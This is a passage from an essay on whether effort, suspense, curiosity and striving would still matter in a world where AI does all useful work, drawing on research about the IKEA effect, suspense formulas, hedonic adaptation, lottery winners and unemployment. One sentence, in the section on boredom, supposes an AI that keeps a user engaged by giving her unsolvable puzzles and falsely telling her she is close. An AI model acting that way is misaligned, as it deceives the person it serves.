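Effort is then worthwhile only if it makes the result more valuable or is rewarding in itself. There is more evidence for the first, but the added value disappears if the person stops caring about the result, because *V* is then zero.

### The IKEA effect

The best-known evidence for the bonus comes from flat-pack furniture. In Norton, Mochon and Ariely's *The IKEA Effect* (2012), 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. They could then buy the box if their bid matched or beat a randomly drawn price, which gave them a reason to bid honestly. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. The boxes were identical, so the builders weren't paying more for a design that suited them.

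In a second experiment, people folded origami frogs and cranes. They bid 23 cents for their own work, while other people bid only 5 cents for it. The folders' bids were nearly as high as the 27 cents that outsiders bid for origami made by experts. Another group of folders expected other students to value their cranes as highly as they did themselves.

The researchers then tested whether work adds value even without a finished product. Pairs of students received small Lego sets, and each student bid on both their own set and their partner's.

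| What the student did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it ready-made | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Built it | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built it, then took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it standing bid significantly more for their own. Those who took theirs apart had done more work, and they could have rebuilt it in minutes. In a last experiment with 39 students, those who finished an IKEA box bid $1.46, and those told to stop two steps before the end bid 59 cents. Everyone did some building, so this experiment can't show whether unfinished work added a little value or none.

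These experiments were small and used cheap objects, but the basic effect has been replicated. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, also found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and traced this to a feeling of ownership. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* reports that five- and six-year-olds in Britain and India preferred a toy they had made to an identical copy, even when two children had made it together.

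The same paper cites earlier work with children in which the amount of effort made no difference. If that is generally true, people value these objects because they made them, and the difficulty matters much less. That would be good news for people who work with AI. *Owning what one did not make* argues that specifying, selecting or editing a work can also make it feel like one's own, as long as those decisions really shape it. This fits Hosanagar and Ahn's finding that students who had planned their AI-drafted stories were prouder of them.

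### Work that comes to nothing

People in the IKEA experiments could take their work home, but in *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec tested what happens to motivation when work visibly comes to nothing. They paid 40 male Harvard students to build identical Lego figures of 40 pieces each. The students got two dollars for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, until the pay reached two cents. They could stop whenever they liked.

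For half of the students, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, then handed back the pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second group 7.2, although the work and the pay were the same. In the first group, quick builders made far more figures than slow ones, as one would expect. Speed made much less difference in the second group, perhaps because even students who were good at the task had stopped caring about it.

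In another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, 104 MIT students looked for pairs of the letter *s* on sheets of random letters. Students who wrote their names on the sheets and saw the experimenter look over each one completed 9.0 sheets on average. Those whose sheets were put on a pile without being looked at completed 6.8, almost as few as the 6.3 completed by those whose sheets went straight into a shredder.

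None of this work was useful to the students, so people evidently don't need much of a purpose to keep going. A row of figures on a desk or a glance from another person was enough, and people could easily have both in a post-instrumental world. But the students wanted more money to continue when something made it obvious that the work was pointless, and an AI that could do the job in a second might make it just as obvious.

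In research on charity, people donate more when a fundraiser involves a five-mile run than when it involves a picnic, which psychologists call the martyrdom effect. But they are less willing to take part in the run when they can see an easy way to raise money for the same cause. Inzlicht and colleagues conclude that effort feels meaningless beside an obvious effortless alternative. For the engineer, this is the most worrying result in the research on effort, because AI would always give her such an alternative.

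The result may not apply to activities like running a marathon, which people want to do themselves. In general, effort may add value less reliably when it is for other people. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* found that people valued a reward more after working for it themselves, but not when the reward went to someone else.

### Effort and felt meaning

An activity can be unpleasant and still feel meaningful. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) give this as their main reason for concern about AI in *Against frictionless AI*. They compare a hiker who climbs to a summit with people who take the chairlift and miss what made the climb worthwhile. They cite experiments in which making a pointless task harder led people to see more purpose in it, and people found their own writing more meaningful than prose ChatGPT had helped them write. People also asked for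 as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the AI's more polished text.

People differ a good deal in how much meaning they find in effort. *Meaningfulness of Effort*, which draws on five studies with 3,323 participants, describes this tendency as a stable trait closely related to industriousness. Someone who scores low on it might lose little if AI made life easier. Independent replications would be valuable because the evidence comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. Michael Inzlicht is an author of *The Effort Paradox*, *Against frictionless AI* and the experiments on pointless tasks.

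Zohar and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which meaning rises with effort up to a point and then falls. They argue that washing machines removed drudgery that did people little good, while AI can also remove the part of intellectual work that people learn from. That distinction is plausible but hard to apply in advance, because some people enjoy work that others find tedious, such as knitting.

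### How hard is best?

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed rock climbers, chess players, dancers and surgeons in the 1970s. Many described becoming so absorbed that they lost track of time, a state he called *flow*. He thought it came most easily when an activity had clear goals and quick feedback, and when it stretched people's skills without exceeding them. People become anxious when a task is too hard and bored when it is too easy. They often say that flow feels effortless, so it may be evidence that they enjoy difficulty, but not that they enjoy effort.

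*Subjective (dis)utility of effort* found that students who judged 100 mentally demanding tasks liked the moderately demanding ones best on average. But some tasks were much more popular than others that took just as much effort, so difficulty explains only part of what people like. The average also compares different tasks, so it doesn't show that making one of them harder would improve it. When the students listed their five favourite leisure activities, 65 out of 77 included watching videos, and only 30 included reading or writing.

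Robert Wilson and colleagues give a more precise answer for learning in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning* (2019). They calculated how difficult training should be for a learner who sorts examples into two categories, such as dots drifting left or right. Each example has a clarity Δ, which is its distance from the borderline. The learner has a precision *β*, which improves with training. If the learner's errors come from noise that follows a bell curve, the probability of a mistake is Φ(−*β*Δ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*.

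The learner improves by making small adjustments in whichever direction reduces mistakes fastest, so its speed of improvement is proportional to Δ*φ*(*β*Δ), where *φ* is the height of the bell curve. Learning is slow when examples are very clear, because the learner makes too few mistakes to learn much, and when they are very unclear, because it is nearly guessing and slightly better precision hardly helps. Learning is fastest at *β*Δ = 1, where the error rate is Φ(−1), or about 16 per cent. The learner is therefore right about 84 per cent of the time, which the title rounds up.

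The 85 per cent figure depends on the assumptions, and noise with more extreme values lowers the optimum to 82 or even 75 per cent. The calculation also assumes two possible answers, gradual learning from errors, and a difficulty that a teacher can adjust smoothly. Wilson and colleagues confirmed it with simulations, including artificial neural networks, but did not test whether people learn algebra or the violin fastest at this rate. The calculation does not account for enjoyment either. By the Elo formula, a chess player who wanted to score 85 per cent would need opponents rated about 300 points lower, and many players would soon tire of beating them.

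An AI could adjust difficulty for each person far more closely than a teacher with thirty pupils could. Marcus's chess program already does something like this by playing at whatever rating a person chooses. A tutor could give the engineer problems just beyond what she managed yesterday, with a hint if she got stuck. Somebody would still have to decide what the tutor should aim for, because the level at which she learned fastest might not be the one she enjoyed most or found most meaningful. A company selling subscriptions would have a reason to choose the level she enjoyed most.

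### Is difficulty good in itself?

Even if people always valued things more after working for them, they might be wrong to do so. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that they are at least partly right. On her account, an achievement consists of a process and its product, such as a climb and reaching the summit. The process has to be difficult, meaning it takes intense effort, and the person has to bring about the product competently, so winning a lottery doesn't count.

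Bradford thinks difficulty is part of what makes achievements valuable, even when their product is worthless. She argues from perfectionism, the view that it is good in itself for people to exercise their characteristic capacities well. One of these is the will, and difficult activities exercise it. Thomas Hurka also defends the value of difficulty, with games as his main example. If Bradford is right, premise 1 of the redundancy argument is false, because effort can have a point without making any difference to the world.

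If people talk themselves into valuing whatever they have suffered for, they would believe difficulty adds value whether or not it does, so their belief is poor evidence. But this effect, called effort justification, works only after the effort, and mountaineers choose hard routes in advance. Many people who have never climbed anything also admire a climber more than a passenger who reached the same summit by helicopter, and they have no effort of their own to justify.

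Pointless difficulty is a harder case for Bradford. The engineer could make her mathematics more difficult by working next to a blaring radio. That would take more effort, and presumably more will, but it is hard to believe her proof would be a greater achievement. Bradford could accept that the extra difficulty adds a little value, but point out that the engineer would do better to spend the same effort on a harder problem. A critic would say that only some kinds of difficulty count, such as those that call for skill or understanding. On that view, the value of an achievement lies in the skill, and difficulty is often a sign of that skill.

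If a genius proves a deep theorem over breakfast without effort, the proof was not difficult for her, so on Bradford's account it was not much of an achievement. Yet many people would admire it more because it came so easily. A defender of the account can reply that they are admiring her tal, the theorem, or the years of study that made the proof possible. These replies explain much of the admiration, but they also show that difficulty is only one of several things people value in great work. Someone who cares mainly about the theorem would be just as happy if an AI had proved it.

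The answer also depends on whether difficulty is relative to the person or to what machines can do. Walking across a room can be a great achievement for someone recovering from a stroke, which suggests that difficulty is relative to the person. If so, an AI that can do mathematics easily doesn't lessen the achievement of someone who finds it hard, just as a crane doesn't lessen a weightlifter's. AI does make the result easier to get, as a chairlift makes it easier to reach a summit, but doing the activity unaided is as hard as it was before.

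So on Bradford's account, the engineer's studies could keep this value in a post-instrumental world, though the fundraising research suggests she might find it hard to feel that they were worthwhile. The device that writes mathematics into her brain threatens the difficulty of her studies more than an AI that outperforms her does. If she used it, the problems she now struggles with would become easy, and she would have to look for harder ones.

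## Does interest depend on not knowing how things will turn out?

Harder problems would interest the engineer partly because she wouldn't know whether she could solve them. *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) quotes the sociologist Roger Caillois, who thought an "outcome known in advance" was incompatible with play. If he was right, an AI that could answer any question and secure any result might make life dull even for people who were free to play all day.

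But the engineer can be unsure about different things, and AI doesn't affect them all in the same way.

She may not know whether a theorem is true, but an AI can tell her in seconds if she asks. She can easily avoid asking about a textbook exercise, but famous results are harder to avoid because they make the news, as Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis did in November 2026.

Knowing that an AI can prove a theorem doesn't help her know whether she can. An AI that had studied her past work might predict that she had a 97 per cent chance of finishing by Thursday, but again she could choose not to ask. A device that made her succeed every time would be a greater threat to her doubt about her own ability.

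An AI might be better than a person at predicting what her friends will do, but some doubt would remain whenever they had reason to be unpredictable. A poker player can know that an opponent bluffs exactly one time in three and still not know whether a particular bet is a bluff.

Someone who doesn't look up the outcome keeps much of this doubt. A football fan who records a match and avoids hearing the score can find the match gripping hours after it ended, even though the result is settled and millions of people know it.

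### How much suspense is left at 99 per cent?

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, define both feelings in terms of what a viewer believes. *Surprise* is how far a belief has just moved, and *suspense* is how far the viewer expects it to move next. For a game between two players, let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability that the viewer gives to one of them winning at time *t*. Then

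surprise = |*p*<sub>t</sub> − *p*<sub>t−1</sub>|

suspense = √E[(*p*<sub>t+1</sub> − *p*<sub>t</sub>)²]

where E means the average over everything that might happen next, weighted by how likely it is. The general version adds up the squared changes for every possible outcome, which for two players just multiplies both quantities by √2.

Suppose a viewer thinks each chess player has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the next move will change White's chance to either 80 or 20 per cent. The two outcomes must be equally likely, or White's chance would not be 50 per cent now. Suspense before the move is √(½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.3²) = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Surprise after the move is also 30 points, whichever outcome occurs.

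Another viewer is watching with an engine on the screen that gives White a 99 per cent chance of winning. Even if the next move will settle the game, suspense is only √(0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99²), or about 10 points. If the move can only shift White's chance to 98 or 100 per cent, suspense falls to 1 point. A huge surprise is still possible, but only in one such game in a hundred.

Chess fans disagree about whether broadcasts should show an engine's evaluation. Say Chess' *The Great Eval Bar Debate* connects the dispute with a longing for slower, deeper commentary. A viewer's blog post, *the case against using computer chess engines during games on stream*, argues that showing the evaluation spoils the suspense and makes the commentators seem pointless. Viewers can hide it, as another user told ColonelHathi1 in *Switch off engine when watching events*.

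A chess engine can also create suspense, because its evaluation assumes strong play from then on, which the player may not manage. In his title match, Gukesh overlooked a winning pawn move. Viewers who could see the move on their screens knew what he should play, but they had the extra worry of whether he would find it.

The formula also suggests that the speed of an answer matters. For a viewer who starts at 50 per cent, the squared changes in belief add up to 0.25 on average by the time the result is known, however the news arrives. If it arrives all at once, the total suspense is √0.25 = 0.5. If it arrives evenly over 25 moves, each move has a suspense of √0.01 = 0.1, and the total is 2.5. Ely and colleagues show that the most suspenseful way to reveal a result is to keep suspense constant and the result open until the end, with plot twists that become rarer but larger. An AI that answers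 in a second resolves as much doubt as a month of investigation, but it leaves almost no time to enjoy the suspense.

Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2019), in *The critical moment is coming*, tested the theory on 263 people with a card game similar to blackjack. Some players lost as soon as their total reached a limit, while others lost only if it was over the limit at the end, so the same card could be tense for one group and harmless for the other. The differences in the suspense the groups reported closely matched the formula's predictions, with a correlation of 0.80.

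The exact formula, though, fit best for only seven individual players. A simpler measure, the average size of the expected change without squaring, fit best for 131. On that measure, the first chess viewer's suspense is still 30 points, but the second viewer's is at most about 2, so the engine reduces suspense even more.

### Do audiences want a close contest?

Television audiences seem to like suspense. In *Unscripted Drama*, Buraimo, Forrest and colleagues (2020) examined viewing figures for nearly 50,000 minutes of English Premier League football and found that both suspense and surprise helped explain how many people were watching.

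But an even contest isn't always suspenseful. Flepp, Pawlowski and Richardson (2025), in *Suspense and Surprise in European Football*, simulated matches between teams of different strengths. Suspense was generally higher when the teams were equal, and it peaked when each team scored an average of half a goal per match. Two teams that never score are also equal, but everyone knows they will draw. Engines have moved top-level correspondence chess towards that extreme by making the players nearly equal and almost every game a draw.

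Fans often seem to attend matches for reasons other than suspense. *Do Sports Fans Really Value Uncertainty of Outcome?* found that Premier League attendance fell as results became harder to predict, apparently because home fans would rather watch their team beat a much weaker side. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences, Loss Aversion, and Live Game Attendance*, Coates, Humphreys and Zhou (2014) offer an explanation based on loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

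Roughly, suppose a fan thinks the home team will win with probability *p*. A win beats her expectations by 1 − *p*, and a defeat falls short of them by *p*. If disappointment counts *λ* times as much as pleasure, her average feeling compared with what she expected is

*p*(1 − *p*) − *λ*(1 − *p*)*p* = −(*λ* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*).

When *λ* is greater than 1, this is lowest at *p* = ½, so an even match is the most painful to anticipate. But *p*(1 − *p*) is also the total squared change in belief that a viewer can expect over the match, which was 0.25 in the chess example. Uncertainty that makes a match exciting for a neutral viewer can therefore make it unpleasant for a loyal fan.

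Studies of attendance haven't reached a consensus. *Contest Outcome Uncertainty and Fan Decisions* (Collins and Humphreys, 2022) reviewed more than 500 statistical models from 97 papers, and the results slightly favoured loss aversion. But a fan who simply likes home wins would also prefer a weak visiting team, and *Outcome uncertainty, home-win preference, and econometric identification of the game uncertainty–attendance relationship* (Coates and Humphreys) discusses how hard it is to tell such explanations apart.

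### Doubts that people would gladly lose

Uncertainty can be much more unpleasant when the stakes are higher. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient waiting for a call about a cancer screening. The formula implies that she is in great suspense, but she would surely prefer to know already. People also buy insurance to make their future income less uncertain. Few people would miss the uncertainty about their health or whether they could pay rent if AI removed it.

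Ely and colleagues accept that someone awaiting the outcome of surgery is in no mood for entertainment. They add that people with nothing at stake, who don't care about the outcome, feel little suspense. That could be a problem in a post-instrumental world, where nothing practical would depend on who won a game or whether a proof worked. But football fans can care intensely about a score that rarely affects their health or income.

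People can also enjoy something when they already know how it ends. Many readers return to favourite novels, and children ask for the same bedtime story every night. In experiments published in 2011, Jonathan Leavitt and Nicholas Christenfeld found that people enjoyed short stories more when they had read a spoiler first, though later studies have had mixed results. A reader who knows the ending can still enjoy the prose and notice how the author prepared for it. Similarly, a mathematician can enjoy a beautiful proof of a theorem she has known for years, so she would still have plenty to appreciate if an AI revealed what is true.

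### Curiosity and getting better

Uncertainty alone doesn't make something interesting. Nobody can predict the next number from a fair lottery machine, but few people would watch one for long without a ticket. According to the *learning progress* hypothesis, people are most curious about things they are getting better at. They can't make progress on a task that they have already mastered or that is impossible. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, explains that researchers first proposed this principle as a way for artificial agents to decide what to learn with little computation.

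Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, studied whether 382 people tracked their learning progress when choosing what to explore. On each turn, a person chose one of four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked. For three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules that ranged from easy to fairly hard. For the fourth, the answers were random. Each person made 250 choices and earned a dollar however well they did.

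The researchers then tried to predict these choices from how often a person had been right in the last 15 guesses about a family and whether that success rate was rising. For more than 70 per cent of people, the two measures together predicted choices better than either did alone. Of the people guided mainly by their progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families. Of those drawn mainly to families they often got wrong, only 35 per cent did, because they spent more time on the random one.

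But people didn't always choose what they were improving at. Those with no particular goal spent a third of their time on the easiest family, and those who expected a test spent 37 per cent of theirs on the random one, perhaps because they didn't realise there was nothing to learn.

Another experiment gives clearer support. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people explore sequences of events that they could partly learn to predict. People were more likely to stay with a sequence while their predictions were improving faster. *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* found no connection between how much people thought they were improving at a game and how often they chose it. But the players hardly improved at those games, so they had little progress to notice.

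If the hypothesis is right, an AI's superiority doesn't have to make the engineer less curious, because her progress is measured against her own earlier results. Asking the AI for every answer would do more harm, since she would stop improving. The device that writes mathematics into her brain would give her one enormous gain and then leave her little to learn in that subject.

### Why play with uncertain success?

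Deterding and colleagues explain play in a similar way, using *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and tries to reduce its errors. *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, which applies the theory to horror films, points out that people seek out uncertainty and enjoy resolving it. Yet the theory seems to imply that they should sit in a dark room, where nothing would surprise them. Deterding and colleagues propose that pleasure comes from reducing uncertainty faster than expected, and in a dark room there is soon none left to reduce. *Playfulness and the meaningful life* gives the same explanation for the fun of learning.

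This would explain why players don't simply choose games they always win, as they might if they only enjoyed doing well. The psychologist John Atkinson gave an older answer. He assumed that people value success more when it is less likely. If the chance of success is *P* and its value is 1 − *P*, the attraction of a task is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the chance of success is 50 per cent.

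Real players don't agree on one best chance of winning. Gandhi, Giuliano and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs That Entertain*, studied 2.8 million matches of the video game League of Legends, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They estimated each team's chance of winning minute by minute and checked who started another match within an hour. People were more likely to play again after suspenseful matches and less likely to after matches in which they had been the favourites throughout, whether or not they won. Winners were most likely to continue if their chance at the start had been 57 per cent, but there was no such peak for losers. Gandhi and colleagues also cite a study in which online chess players most enjoyed opponents rated about 250 points above them, against whom the Elo formula gives an expected score of 19 per cent.

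Some popular games are still further from an even contest. "Idle" games run largely by themselves and seem to offer no challenge, while "Soulslike" games make even skilled players fail repeatedly. Deterding and colleagues argue that both regularly let players do better than they expected. That may be true, but the explanation might fit any game people like. A stronger test would measure players' expectations beforehand and use them to predict who would enjoy the game.

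Game designers could also adjust uncertainty deliberately. Gandhi and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a version of League of Legends that revealed the likely winner in a more engaging way. They predicted that this version would increase further play by 43 per cent as much as winning a match does, compared with losing. But two of the researchers worked for the game's maker, and people may play another match without having enjoyed the last one.

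### Boredom when every result is certain

Struk, Scholer and Danckert (2021), in *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom*, studied what happens when players always win. They told 194 students that a computer opponent at rock-paper-scissors had a strategy the students could work out and exploit. But the game was rigged so that half of the students won all 20 rounds and the others lost all 20, whatever they chose.

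On average, the winners rated their control at 78 out of 100 and their boredom at 54, while the losers rated their control at 19 and their boredom at 40. Winning every time was more boring than losing every time, even though both groups cared equally about winning. Across all the students, those who felt either very much or very little control were the most bored. This pattern explained only about 9 per cent of the differences in boredom.

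People with a capable AI could face both kinds of boredom. If the engineer can get any result by asking, she is like a student who wins every round. If the result will come about whatever she does, she may also feel that she has no influence over it. The winning students were in both situations, because they won every round whatever they chose. They felt in control only because they believed they had found the computer's strategy. The experiment can't show how bored they would have been if they had known their choices made no difference, which is closer to what people in a post-instrumental world would know.

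In a second experiment, 82 students played 80 rounds against a computer that chose at random, so they all won about a third of the time. Those who believed there was a strategy to discover rated their boredom at 28, compared with 43 for those who knew the computer was random, but they were also more frustrated. The prospect of gaining control seems to have kept them interested even though they never gained it.

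The engineer could have that prospect for real if she chose problems she can't yet solve and left the AI switched off. But the students' hope kept them interested even though it was false. So an AI whose only aim was to keep the engineer from being bored could give her unsolvable puzzles and tell her she was getting close.

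## What happens to people who no longer need to strive?

A person who can get any result by asking may be delighted at first and then get used to it. Psychologists call this *hedonic adaptation*, the return of happiness towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. If people adapted completely, the comforts of a post-instrumental world would bring no lasting happiness to make up for losing the need to strive. Studies of lottery winners, unemployed people, pensioners and people with a guaranteed income show how far people adapt and what else changes when they have less need to work.

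### A simple model of adaptation

Suppose happiness depends on the gap between what a person has, *x*, and a reference level, *r*, which is what she has come to regard as normal:

happiness = *x*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub>

In each period, the reference level moves towards what she has and closes a fraction *a* of the gap:

*r*<sub>t+1</sub> = *r*<sub>t</sub> + *a*(*x*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub>)

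If the retired engineer's circumstances improve by 10 and her reference level closes half the gap each period, the improvement feels like 10, then 5, then 2.5. By the fourth period her reference level has risen by 8.75, so if she lost the improvement then, she would feel 8.75 worse than she did at the start, even though her circumstances would be the same.

If her circumstances improve by 10 in every period, the gap grows towards 20 and stays there, because each new gain makes up for the one she is getting used to. In this model, people stay happy by continuing to gain, however much they already have. That would be bad news for a world where AI had already provided everything it could. The engineer might still make gains of her own, for example by getting better at mathematics.

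But the reference level may never catch up completely. If it eventually rises by only 60 per cent of the improvement, a gain of 10 feels like 10 at first, then 7, then 5.5, and eventually 4. Studies of adaptation are largely about which of these two versions is closer to the truth.

### When dissatisfaction is useful

Adaptation has an advantage, since people who stop noticing what stays the same can pay more attention to what changes. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to work out when it helps. Their artificial agents explored a grid by trial and error, looking for the one square that held food. A standard agent learned only from the reward *r* at each step, which was 1 on the food and 0 on an empty square. Other agents learned from a combination of three terms:

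*w*<sub>1</sub>*r* + *w*<sub>2</sub>(*r* − *Q*) + *w*<sub>3</sub>(*r* − *ρ*)

*Q* is the value the agent has learned to expect from a move, so the second term works much like the moving reference level. The third term compares the reward with an aspiration level, *ρ*. The weights set how much each term counts, and the researchers treated the total as the agent's happiness at that moment.

On a small grid where an agent could stay on the food once it found it, the best agents using only comparison collected 2,097 units of food on average, and the best standard agents collected 1,322. With an aspiration level of 0.95, a comparison agent counts an empty square as −0.95, which pushes it towards squares it hasn't tried. A standard agent counts every empty square as zero, so it wanders among them at random.

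Expectations became useful when the food occasionally moved. A standard agent learned to value the old location so highly that it stayed there long after the food had gone. It collected 840 units over its lifetime, compared with 2,669 for an agent that used only comparison and 2,846 for one that also used expectations.

However, agents whose aspirations were too high rated every square so badly that they learned poor routes. When several options were almost equally good, comparison left agents constantly dissatisfied without improving their choices. Even the agents that collected the most food tended to experience moderate unhappiness.

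Dissatisfaction therefore did more good than harm for agents that had to find food and might have to find it again. In a post-instrumental world, AI would find it for them, so people would still be dissatisfied but lose most of the benefit, unless they altered their minds so that they never tired of pleasure. This comparison is loose, because a number in a program is not a feeling. The simulations also show only that a mind prone to dissatisfaction can be useful. They can't show that human minds evolved this way for that reason.

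### Do lottery winners end up no happier?

The best-known evidence for complete adaptation comes from a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 22 non-winners from the same areas, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the non-winners rated theirs at 3.82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The winners also took less pleasure than the non-winners in everyday things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

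This became the popular claim that winning the lottery makes nobody happier. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* cited the study to argue that a lottery can't buy happiness. The psychologist Dan Gilbert went further in a talk quoted in Collins's *How happy is a paraplegic*, telling his audience that lottery winners and paraplegics are equally happy a year later. Ten years after the talk, he admitted that he had misstated the study. The accident victims had rated their happiness at 2.96, more than a point below the winners.

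A study of 22 winners can't rule out a large effect either. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) converted the study's result to a gain of 0.014 standard deviations in happiness per $100,000 won, with a standard error of 0.025. The average prize was about $1.2 million in 2011 prices, so the data are compatible with effects from a fall of about 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.7. Brickman and his colleagues also interviewed people only once, so they had no record of how happy the winners had been before they won.

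Panel studies question the same people year after year, so they can be used to compare people's satisfaction before and after an event. They show that adaptation depends heavily on the event. In German data that Richard Lucas and colleagues published in 2003, people became a little more satisfied around the time they married and were back near their old level within a few years. Lucas later found that people who became disabled stayed much less satisfied, with little sign of recovery. *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, which also uses German panel data, found that lottery wins raised life satisfaction, especially big wins.

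The Swedish study by Lindqvist and colleagues gives the best evidence on whether such a gain lasts. They surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, without mentioning lotteries in the invitation, and received 3,362 replies. For one lottery, they compared each big winner with four people of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets but won no large prize. For another, they compared people who had won different amounts in the same year under the same rules. Within each group, only luck decided who won more.

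Every $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, so a prize of $500,000 would add about a third of a point on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded over the years they studied, and among people who had won at least 11 years earlier it was, if anything, larger. The popular claim is therefore wrong about life satisfaction. But the survey didn't measure winners' satisfaction in the first five years, so they may have partly adapted by then and stopped, as in the version of the model that settles at 4.

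The claim is closer to true for everyday feelings. When the researchers asked people how happy they were, or how often they had recently felt strained or depressed, the effects were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Most of the winners' gain in life satisfaction seemed to come from being more satisfied with their finances, and there was no clear sign that they enjoyed their friends or homes more.

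Winners also kept working, though they cut their work modestly and spread the reduction over many years. This is some evidence against the idea that people make an effort only when they have to, but most prizes were too small to retire on. A prize of $100,000 pays about $6,000 a year for 20 years, far too little to meet every need.

### What a job provides besides pay

Unemployment shows what a job had been giving people without their noticing, though it is not a fair picture of life with AI because unemployed people have usually lost their income too. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. In about three-quarters of its families, nobody had a job. The villagers had far more time to read, yet borrowing from the local library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped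 charging for loans. Men walked slowly and kept stopping in the street. Many of them could hardly account for their day, while the women still had households to run.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, describe the theory that Jahoda later built on this work. People take jobs to earn money, but she thought a job also provides five things that they need to stay mentally healthy:

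- **Time structure.** Work divides up the day, the week and the year. Without it, free time becomes what the Marienthal study called a "tragic gift".
- **Social contact.** People regularly meet others from outside their family.
- **Collective purpose.** They feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- **Status.** Other people respect them for having a job, almost whatever the job is.
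- **Activity.** Goals set by somebody else get them moving when they might otherwise do nothing.

Paul and colleagues combined many studies and found that employed people reported more of all five than unemployed people did. Each of the five, as well as money, helped to predict mental health when the others were held constant. Together they accounted for a substantial 19 per cent of the differences in mental health between people. This doesn't prove that lacking these things caused the distress, because people who are already depressed may find it harder to see friends or plan a day.

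People adapt to unemployment much less well than to marriage. In 2004, Lucas and colleagues reported on more than 24,000 Germans followed for up to 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life and, on average, did not fully recover even after finding new work.

An experiment in a refugee camp in Bangladesh separated the effects of work from the effects of pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues split 745 people into three groups. They gave one group a simple job, another the same amount in cash without work, and the third neither. The job improved people's psychological well-being far more than cash alone. When the researchers offered workers the chance to continue for a short time without pay, 66 per cent were willing. The offer may have been more attractive there than elsewhere because people in the camp had very few other ways to spend their time.

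A later experiment in Marienthal offered a guaranteed job to residents who had been out of work for a long time, and nearly all of them accepted. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), written by two economists who evaluated the programme, reports that participants gained a great deal in all five of the things on Jahoda's list. But the programme aimed to provide socially useful work, and in a post-instrumental world there would be none left to guarantee. A government could still organise activities that gave people a timetable and company, but it is unclear whether anyone would feel useful doing a job that a machine could do better.

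### What changes at retirement

Jahoda's list seems to predict that retired people would be nearly as unhappy as unemployed people. Paul and colleagues found that retired people reported almost as little time structure, social contact, purpose, status and activity as unemployed people, and that the two groups clearly differed only in money.

Yet retirement can be a relief. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used German panel data to follow people into retirement. Those who had been working were about as satisfied afterwards as before, while those who had been unemployed became markedly more satisfied. Their days may not have changed much, since they had no job before or after retiring. The researchers' explanation is that retired people, unlike unemployed people, are not expected to work. If that is right, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to do what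 society expects. They also no longer had to look for jobs or deal with the employment office, which may explain some of the improvement.

Retirement affects people in quite different ways. In a 2007 study of older Americans, Mo Wang found that about 70 per cent kept roughly the same level of well-being through retirement. About a quarter became less happy at first and then recovered, and a small group became happier, often after leaving stressful or unpleasant jobs. Health and income matter a good deal, and people forced out by illness or redundancy tend to fare worse than those who chose to leave.

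Retirement can give people a stronger sense of purpose. In 2021 Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans analysed data on about 8,000 Americans. People with plenty to look forward to may retire earlier, so the researchers used the ages at which Americans become eligible for public pensions to isolate the effect of retirement itself. They found that retirement increased sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. Having to work had apparently got in the way of things these people cared about more.

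This is encouraging for a world without necessary work, but the retired engineer's daughter may still need someone to look after the boy on Thursdays. Pensioners can find purpose in helping their families, volunteering or sitting on committees, all of which depend on somebody needing the help.

### Money without conditions

Experiments with a guaranteed income test what younger people do when they have less need to earn. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest American trial, in which 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked. Another 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

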